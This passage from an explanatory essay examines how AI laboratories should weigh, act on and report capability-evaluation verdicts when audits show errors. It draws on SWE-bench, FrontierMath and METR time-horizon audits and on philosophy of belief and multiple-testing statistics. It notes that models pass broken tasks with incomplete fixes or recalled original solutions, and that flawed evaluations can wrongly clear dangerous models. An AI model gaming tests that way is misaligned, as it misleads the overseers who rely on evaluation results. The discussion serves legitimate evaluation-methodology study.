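If the flaws affect both models equally, both scores are about 15 points too low, but A is still ten tasks ahead. If A passed 21 more of the flawed tasks than B did, B is actually ahead by 11. The order reverses whenever A's lead on the flawed tasks is larger than its overall lead.

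Such a difference is realistic. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the problem report doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, which suggests that the release notes were in its training data. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A model can therefore gain a lead because its training data contained more of the answers.

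In the six months before the audit, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, a gain of 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were nearly impossible. It would therefore be rash to treat a lead of ten tasks as evidence that one model is the better programmer.

OpenAI's post names only a few of the flawed tasks its engineers identified, so most readers know only the error rate for an unusual part of the test. The errors also affect scores in both directions, because strict tests lower them while exposure to the answers raises them. Even with the 82 known flaws, the verdict that model A can do at least half of the tasks would hold, since removing 16.4 points from its 80 per cent leaves 63.6, but the verdict that A is better than B would not.

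### SWE-bench Pro and errors in both directions

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew the advice in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks among them. But the filter screened the whole public set, not just the tasks that one model found hard, so OpenAI has better grounds for an overall estimate here than it had for SWE-bench Verified.

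The rate still depends on who judges the tasks. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. This differs from OpenAI's figure partly because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's engineers thought that weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, were the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the review by agents.

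The best scores confirm that some broken tasks can still be passed. Leading models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or 587. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model that passed 587 must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It might have written incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch, guessed what the tests required, or remembered or copied the original solutions.

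Suppose a laboratory concluded from that score that a model could do at least half of the tasks. In the worst case, the model passed all 219 or so broken tasks without deserving to, and its correct score is 50.3 per cent, just enough for the verdict to hold. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the worst-case score is 46.2 per cent, which would make the verdict wrong. The worst case is very unlikely, since many of the broken tasks reject good work, but the error rate alone can't rule it out because it doesn't separate undeserved passes from undeserved failures.

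OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions about safety and deployment, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Overly strict tests and graders that underrate models are the bigger worry when the verdict is that a model is below a danger threshold.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random sample of problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

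Epoch AI released a corrected problem set on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch repaired 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent.

A random sample avoids the bias of looking only at tasks that models fail, but it still underestimates the error rate if reviewers miss errors, which is easy when a problem would take a specialist hours or days. If 42 per cent of the problems were already faulty in 2024, those reviewers caught only about one error in eight. The set has grown since then, so the rate in 2024 may have been different, but 5 per cent is hard to believe.

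Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The design of the problems helps to explain the rise. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing one at under 1 per cent. A mistaken answer key will therefore mark many correct solutions as wrong, but will seldom mark a wrong one as correct, because the model would have to reach the same mistaken answer.

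Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's blog, gathers before-and-after scores for two systems on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 rose from about 35.4 to 72.5 per cent, and Google's AI co-mathematician from 48 to about 75.6. Google's system stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 12.6 points to 3.1. A laboratory that had used the old scores to conclude that neither system could solve half of these problems would have been wrong about both, but its verdict that Google's system did better would have stood.

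These numbers need some caution because they come from different sources and because Google's system, unlike the other models, had no limit on computing power in the first test. The rise for GPT-5.5 is also suspiciously large. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 35.4 per cent was presumably 17 out of 48. The corrected set has 41 problems that count, and Epoch repaired 12 Tier 4 problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before the repairs and solved all 12 afterwards, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 70.7 per cent. Corrected answers could therefore account for nearly all of the rise, but only if GPT-5.5 went from failing to solving almost every repaired problem. Some of the rise probably came from different settings or from luck.

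Other verdicts from the old benchmark are much safer. In November 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested scored above 2 per cent. Even if about two in five of the problems were faulty then, as in 2026, and every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, no model's correct score would have been above about 44 per cent. The conclusion that those models couldn't solve half of the problems therefore holds up.

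### METR's correction moves many results at once

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, made a mistake of another kind. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR tests each model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes an expert time t, the model's chance of success is

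1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is a half. The model's 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, that is about a tenth of h, and if β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old calculation included a penalty for large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the available tasks, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50 per cent, so their 50 per cent horizons were too long, while those of weak models tended to be too short. The 80 per cent horizons were generally too short for all models, because a shallow curve drops below 80 per cent sooner. On 3 March 2026, METR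 removed the effect of the penalty, and the 50 per cent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less.

Suppose a laboratory used the old method to measure the horizons of four models at 9, 11, 12 and 14 hours, and counted any model at ten hours or more as dangerous. If the correction cuts every horizon by 20 per cent, they become 7.2, 8.8, 9.6 and 11.2 hours. The correction overturns the verdicts on the second and third models together, but doesn't change the order of the four.

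In this example, the laboratory could have worked out which verdicts were at risk before redoing the calculation. If a correction can lower a horizon by no more than 20 per cent, a ten-hour threshold leaves only models with horizons between 10 and 12.5 hours in doubt. The verdicts no longer have equal support once the laboratory knows the direction and maximum size of the error. For a recent model below a threshold, a correction that lowers its 50 per cent horizon supports the verdict. But if the laboratory had cleared the model because its 80 per cent horizon was short, the same correction would count against the verdict, because that horizon was probably underestimated.

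This differs in three ways from learning that exactly one of 20 verdicts is wrong:

- The verdicts tend to stand or fall together. As in the calculation for a shared flaw, confirming one is usually good news for the others, whereas after an exactly-one report it is slightly bad news.
- Pollock's argument for collective defeat doesn't get started. Nobody can deduce that V7 is false from the other 19 verdicts and the news that a method was biased. If the other 19 are right, the bias was probably too small to matter, and V7 is probably right too.
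- Nobody has to search through the verdicts for the false one. METR changed one calculation and recomputed every model's result.

Correcting one mistake doesn't make the new figures exact. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the upper end of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its estimated horizon, so a 20 per cent change is relatively small. But that range reflects which tasks happen to be in the test, and wouldn't reveal a mistake in the method. METR acknowledges that finding one clear mistake raises concerns about others. Most of the reasonable alternatives it tried would further shorten recent models' 50 per cent horizons, though generally within the existing ranges.

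One METR experiment shows that a score can mislead even when no test item is faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine. The altered results were strictly better, but removing the surprising failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50 per cent at a shorter task length. A laboratory that treated a horizon above ten hours as dangerous would have flagged the real model and cleared the improved one.

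The time estimates are another shared weakness. METR's enlarged task set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too long, the horizons of all the strongest models are probably too long as well. A choice about method can also affect one verdict far more than most others. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes but makes little difference to most other models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, which casts doubt on a group of results without showing that any of them is wrong.

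### How close do these audits come to the philosophers' case?

None of these four audits concluded that exactly one verdict was wrong. The philosophers' case is an idealisation that should be hard to match, because an auditor usually learns that a verdict is wrong by finding the mistake, and then knows which verdict it is. Otherwise, the auditor estimates how many are wrong from a sample or a filter, which gives a rate rather than an exact number.

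People who rely on an auditor's summary are the most likely to know exactly how many items are flawed without knowing which. The closest example is Epoch's notice of 11 May. For a month, its readers knew that about a third of the problems probably had fatal errors but not which ones. Even the later changelog gives only the number of problems repaired and removed in each part of the benchmark, and nearly all of the problems are private. Similarly, readers of OpenAI's first audit know that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks are flawed but have the names of only a few.

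In both cases, though, the unidentified errors are in items, and they are so common that the philosophers' theories agree. If a third of the answer keys are wrong and nothing distinguishes the wrong ones from the rest, each key is about 67 per cent likely to be right. At a threshold of 0.9, that is too low for belief on both the Lockean and the probable-knowledge view, and Smith would also give up the keys if they were equally supported and independent. The theories disagree when errors are rare, such as when one verdict in 20 is wrong.

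The 2024 review of FrontierMath happened to find that same rate, but the later audit found errors about eight times as often. In practice, then, a laboratory that receives a count of errors has to ask how many the auditor could have missed.

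## What should people act on and report while the error is unidentified?

A laboratory can't stop all its work until someone has found every error. In the running example, customers are waiting for some of the 20 models, and the head of evaluations has to decide which to release, which to retest and what to tell people, possibly before she has settled what to believe.

### Treating a verdict as given

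L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) separates two attitudes that she could take to a verdict. For Cohen, as Dellsén explains in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. To accept something is to have a policy of treating it as given when you decide what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not you feel that it is true. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary, and it doesn't require much confidence. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but accepts that the client is innocent while she argues the case, though she needn't accept it at brunch with her friends.

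Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another, and that such acceptance is more than pretending or supposing. In the essay's 1999 reprint, he describes people as planners with limited resources who need to coordinate with each other. The team preparing to launch model 7 fits that description. If its members reopened the question of the model's safety at every meeting, they could not move on to tasks such as ordering servers.

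So the head of evaluations could accept V7 for one project and V8 for another, without ever treating all 20 verdicts as given at once. Cohen thought that the things a person accepts should be consistent in any context. Dellsén points out that this implies an author can't rationally admit in her preface that her book contains a mistake. Dellsén requires consistency only among the things a person treats as given in order to explain a particular subject. A historian of European emigration to North America can use every claim in her book to explain the emigration and still admit in the preface that the book contains errors, because the admission doesn't help explain emigration.

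The auditor's report is harder to keep separate because it is about the models, so it bears on every decision to release one. Accepting V7 may be a sensible way to plan a launch, but it can't show that the launch is safe enough. Dellsén thinks practical decisions should rest on degrees of confidence, not on acceptance. For example, you might choose a seafood restaurant on the off chance that it serves clams, without believing or accepting that it does.

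### Do higher stakes call for more evidence?

Some philosophers think that the stakes affect what a person may believe as well as what she should do. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, surveys this view and describes a case from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. Jeremy is about to take a train from Boston and doesn't much care whether it is an express. Another passenger tells him that it makes all the little stops, including Foxboro. Matt, who urgently needs to get to Foxboro, overhears them. The argument then runs:

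1. If you know something, you may act as if it is true.
2. Jeremy and Matt have the same evidence that the train stops at Foxboro, and Jeremy seems to know that it does.
3. Matt may not act as if it does, because he ought to check before he gets on.
4. So Matt doesn't know that the train stops at Foxboro, and the only relevant difference between him and Jeremy is what each has at stake.

Fantl and McGrath similarly claim that you are justified in believing something only if it is rational for you "to prefer as if" it were true (quoted in Weatherson, *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*). In the philosophy of science, Richard Rudner made a related claim in 1953, that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough (quoted in Fantl and McGrath, *Pragmatic Encroachment*, 2009).

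Critics mostly attack step 1. A surgeon who has studied a patient's chart may know that the left kidney should be removed, but should still check the chart again before operating. Timothy Williamson suggests that Matt may know that the train stops at Foxboro without knowing that he knows it, and that people judge this gap more harshly when a lot is at stake. Baron Reed and Keith DeRose point out that one person can be in two practical situations at once. Suppose the head of evaluations is deciding on the same afternoon whether to let model 7 summarise her meeting notes and whether to release it to the public. If stakes determine what she knows, she seems both to know V7 and not to know it.

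The distinction between belief and acceptance avoids this difficulty. She can treat V7 as given when choosing a model to summarise her notes, but not when considering a public release, without changing her belief about model 7. Under both accounts, she should be more cautious about the release, but neither gives a figure for how much more.

### Releasing one model or several

Let b be the benefit of releasing a safe model and h the net harm of releasing the dangerous one, and let holding a model back count as zero. For model 7:

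1. The expected value of release is 0.95b − 0.05h.
2. This is above zero when 0.95b > 0.05h, or h < 19b.

More generally, if a verdict has probability p, releasing the model is worthwhile only if h/b is less than p/(1 − p). This condition has the same form as the threshold for belief derived from accuracy, but it depends on harm and benefit instead of the value of true and false beliefs, so the two thresholds can differ. Someone with a belief threshold of 0.9 may believe V7 when its probability is 0.95, but if the harm would be 50 times the benefit, she should not release model 7 unless V7 is more than 98 per cent likely.

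If she releases k of the 20 models, the chance that the dangerous one is among them is k/20. That is 10 per cent for two models, 25 per cent for five, 50 per cent for ten and 100 per cent for all 20. A laboratory that tolerates at most a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model can therefore release any two, but not three. Each verdict can support the release of its own model, although together they don't support releasing all 20.

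Expected value alone doesn't give this result. If benefits and harms add up, releasing all 20 models is worth 19b − h, which is 20 times the expected value of releasing one. If h is 10b, releasing one is worth 0.45b and releasing all 20 is worth 9b. Someone who goes by these sums should release all of them, knowing that one is dangerous.

But the benefits of related models probably overlap, since a customer who already has one gains less from another. Suppose the first model released is worth b if it is safe, the second b/2, the third b/3 and so on, and that h is 5b. Each release then adds 0.25b to the expected harm. The expected benefits of the first four releases are 0.95b, 0.475b, 0.317b and 0.238b, so the laboratory should stop after three.

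There is also a moral objection to adding everything up, similar to Smith's objection to convicting all 100 looters. Releasing a dangerous model can hurt people, even though a false belief about a model may wrong nobody.

### Which models to test again

Suppose the laboratory has a retest that always clears safe models and always catches dangerous ones. It retests 15 of the 20 models and clears them all. The error must then be in one of the other five verdicts, so each of those is only 80 per cent likely to be right, although the files on those five models contain nothing new. If m verdicts remain unchecked, each has a probability of 1 − 1/m of being right, and releasing one of those models is worthwhile only if h is less than (m − 1)b.

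| Models cleared by retests | Verdicts left unchecked | Probability of each unchecked verdict | Release is worthwhile only if the harm is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95% | 19 times the benefit |
| 5 | 15 | 93.3% | 14 times the benefit |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 times the benefit |
| 15 | 5 | 80% | 4 times the benefit |
| 18 | 2 | 50% | the benefit |

With h at 10b, she could reasonably have released any one of the 20 models before the retests. Once 15 have passed, she should hold back the other five. A laboratory that retests its most important models and releases the rest based on the original 95 per cent figure would make a serious mistake.

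On average, though, retesting leaves confidence in each unchecked verdict at 95 per cent. The 15 retests had a 75 per cent chance of finding the dangerous model, which would have made the other five verdicts certain, and a 25 per cent chance of not finding it, which would have left each of those verdicts at 80 per cent.

She should retest the models she wants to release. If she wants to release three, there is an 85 per cent chance that all three pass, and she can then release them and stop testing, provided she doesn't release any of the other 17. If one of the three fails, she has found the dangerous model and can release any of the others. Retesting a model she doesn't plan to release is useful only if it is the dangerous one, or if every other model passes.

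If all 20 models are already in use, she needs to find the dangerous one as quickly as possible. Since each is equally likely to be dangerous, she should start with those that could do the most harm, perhaps because they have the most users. The search will take 10.45 retests on average and at most 19, because if 19 models pass, the last must be the dangerous one.

Retests also cost money and time. If she would otherwise release model 7 unchecked, a perfect retest saves an expected harm of 0.05h, so it is worth up to 0.5b when h is 10b. If she would otherwise hold the model back, the retest gives her a 95 per cent chance of gaining b, so it is worth up to 0.95b. These figures ignore what the result would tell her about other models, which can matter a lot when few verdicts remain unchecked, since one retest settles the last two.

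If she is told that at least one verdict is wrong, rather than exactly one, the point at which she can stop checking changes. Suppose each verdict was independently 95 per cent likely to be right before the report. If 15 models pass, each of the other five verdicts is 77.9 per cent likely to be right, about the same as with exactly one error. But finding one dangerous model no longer clears the unchecked ones, since there may be others, and only returns their verdicts to 95 per cent.

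Real retests also miss dangerous models. If a retest clears a dangerous model one time in five, then after 15 models have passed, each of the other five verdicts is 87.5 per cent likely to be right, and each retested one is 97.5 per cent likely. If the retest repeats the flaw that hid the danger, every model will pass and every verdict will stay at 95 per cent. She should therefore choose a method that could have caught what the original test missed, even if it costs more per model.

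### Statistical corrections for 20 tests

Statisticians have methods for limiting errors across many tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, which is the claim the evidence might rule out, and produces a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis for each of the 20 models is that the model is dangerous. A low p-value then counts as a positive finding that the model is below the threshold, and a false positive is a dangerous model that passes the test.

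If the laboratory clears every model with a p-value of 0.05 or less, a dangerous model has at most a 5 per cent chance of being cleared. But if all 20 models were dangerous and the tests were independent, there could be a 64 per cent chance of clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a model needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to be cleared. The chance of clearing at least one dangerous model is then at most 5 per cent, even if the tests are not independent, because 20 risks of at most 0.0025 add up to at most 0.05.

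Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less demanding aim, which is to limit the expected share of errors among the positive findings. They called this share the false discovery rate. To keep it at or below 5 per cent in 20 tests:

1. Put the p-values in order, from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on in steps of 0.0025 up to 0.05 for the highest.
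3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and clear that model and every model before it.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two heart attack treatments that made 15 comparisons of deaths and other events. Bonferroni's limit for each p-value is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and only three results, on allergic reactions and bleeding, pass. The reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095, does not pass. It passes under their own procedure because its p-value is the fourth lowest, and the limit for that rank is 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013.

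Suppose the 20 verdicts are equally supported, with a p-value of 0.03 for every model. The Bonferroni correction clears none of them, while Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure clears all 20, because the last p-value is within its limit of 0.05. Neither method ever clears some equally supported models and not others.

The choice between them depends on how the laboratory will use the results. Benjamini and Hochberg say that controlling the chance of any error is important when one error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. "None of the models we are releasing is dangerous" is such a conclusion. They recommend their own method for tasks such as screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads only waste some effort in the next round. A laboratory could reasonably use it to decide which models get more expensive tests.

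Neither method was designed for a case in which an auditor reports an error without identifying it. Once the head of evaluations knows that exactly one of the 20 clearances is wrong, the attempt to avoid any error has failed, and the share of errors is 5 per cent. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure allows up to 5 per cent on average, so the auditor's report isn't a sign that the procedure went wrong, but it isn't a reason to release all 20 models either. Their 1995 proof also assumes that the tests are independent, and p-values are misleading if the test can't detect the danger.

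The choice of null hypothesis also matters. Many laboratories might take "the model is safe" as the null hypothesis and raise an alarm when they can reject it. A Bonferroni correction would then reduce false alarms by making every alarm harder to trigger, so dangerous models would pass more often.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is also different from a 5 per cent chance that a given verdict is wrong. The rate is the share of dangerous models that the test clears, while the chance that a clearance is wrong also depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose a test clears 5 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of safe ones, and a laboratory runs it on 1,000 models. If 100 of them are dangerous, the test clears five dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so 0.7 per cent of its clearances are wrong. If 900 are dangerous, it clears 45 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so 36 per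 cent of its clearances are wrong. After the auditor's report, V7 has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong because there is instead one error, equally likely to be in any of 20 verdicts.

### What to tell other people

Each of the 20 verdicts is probably true, but if the laboratory published only the verdicts, readers would conclude that none of the models is dangerous, which the laboratory knows to be false. Adding the auditor's report would correct this, as long as people who look up a single model also see it.

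It could instead give each verdict a probability of 95 per cent. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, note that talking only about probabilities dissolves the preface paradox but leaves open what a person outright believes. They keep outright belief and ask how probable each claim must be for a person to believe the whole list. The chance that a list contains any error is at most the sum of each item's chance of being wrong, so 20 verdicts that are each 99.5 per cent likely to be right are at least 90 per cent likely to all be right. Bonzio and colleagues call their view "quasi-dogmatism", because it allows belief only in what is nearly certain. The view doesn't allow belief in the whole list after the auditor's report, since the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is then zero.

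A published report can do without outright belief more easily than a person can, and can give a probability for each of the 20 verdicts instead. The laboratory also has to say that exactly one verdict is wrong. Otherwise, a reader who took the verdicts to be independent would calculate a 36 per cent chance that all were right and a 26 per cent chance that two or more were wrong, when both chances are zero. Whenever a retest clears a model, the laboratory has to revise the probabilities.

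Or it could say that nearly all the verdicts are right. *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox* (Cevolani, 2017) discusses Hannes Leitgeb's suggestion that an author who publishes a book commits herself only to a claim of this kind. Here the claim would be that 19 of the 20 verdicts are true, without saying which. It is consistent with the auditor's report and, in this case, certain. Cevolani objects that such a claim carries too little information to approximate the truth well. A customer who read only that 19 of 20 unnamed models were below the threshold would learn nothing about any particular model's tests.

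Cevolani instead proposes putting forward the whole list as the best available approximation to the truth. For example, Newton's theory is false, but it is closer to the whole truth about the planets than the true but uninformative statement that they orbit the sun. He measures the closeness of a list of separate claims about n matters by subtracting φ times the number of false claims from the number of true claims, then dividing the result by n, where φ is the weight given to a falsehood. The 20 verdicts, with one wrong, score 0.95 − 0.05φ, compared with zero for saying nothing.

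Adding a claim raises the expected score only if its probability is above φ/(φ + 1). This is the accuracy threshold again, but Cevolani uses it to defend accepting the whole list, even when the list is sure to contain an error.

He counts this as a kind of belief because it aims at truth, not just usefulness. He also holds that an author who believes her whole book does not believe that it contains an error, even if she has reason to. That is a possible reading of a modest preface, but it hardly fits someone who has heard from a reliable auditor that there is an error. The proposal works better for reporting, because the laboratory can publish its list as an approximation and print the auditor's finding beside it.

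Even then, the score depends on how many verdicts are wrong, but not on how serious the errors are. The list scores 0.95 − 0.05φ whether the wrong verdict concerns a model that is barely over the threshold or one that could help someone build a biological weapon. Wrongly calling a safe model dangerous would also lower the score as much as wrongly calling a dangerous one safe. The laboratory could give more serious errors more weight, but the score would then measure expected harm as well as closeness to the truth. A hospital that uses only model 7 would still need to know how likely model 7 is to be the dangerous one, and what it could do if it is.
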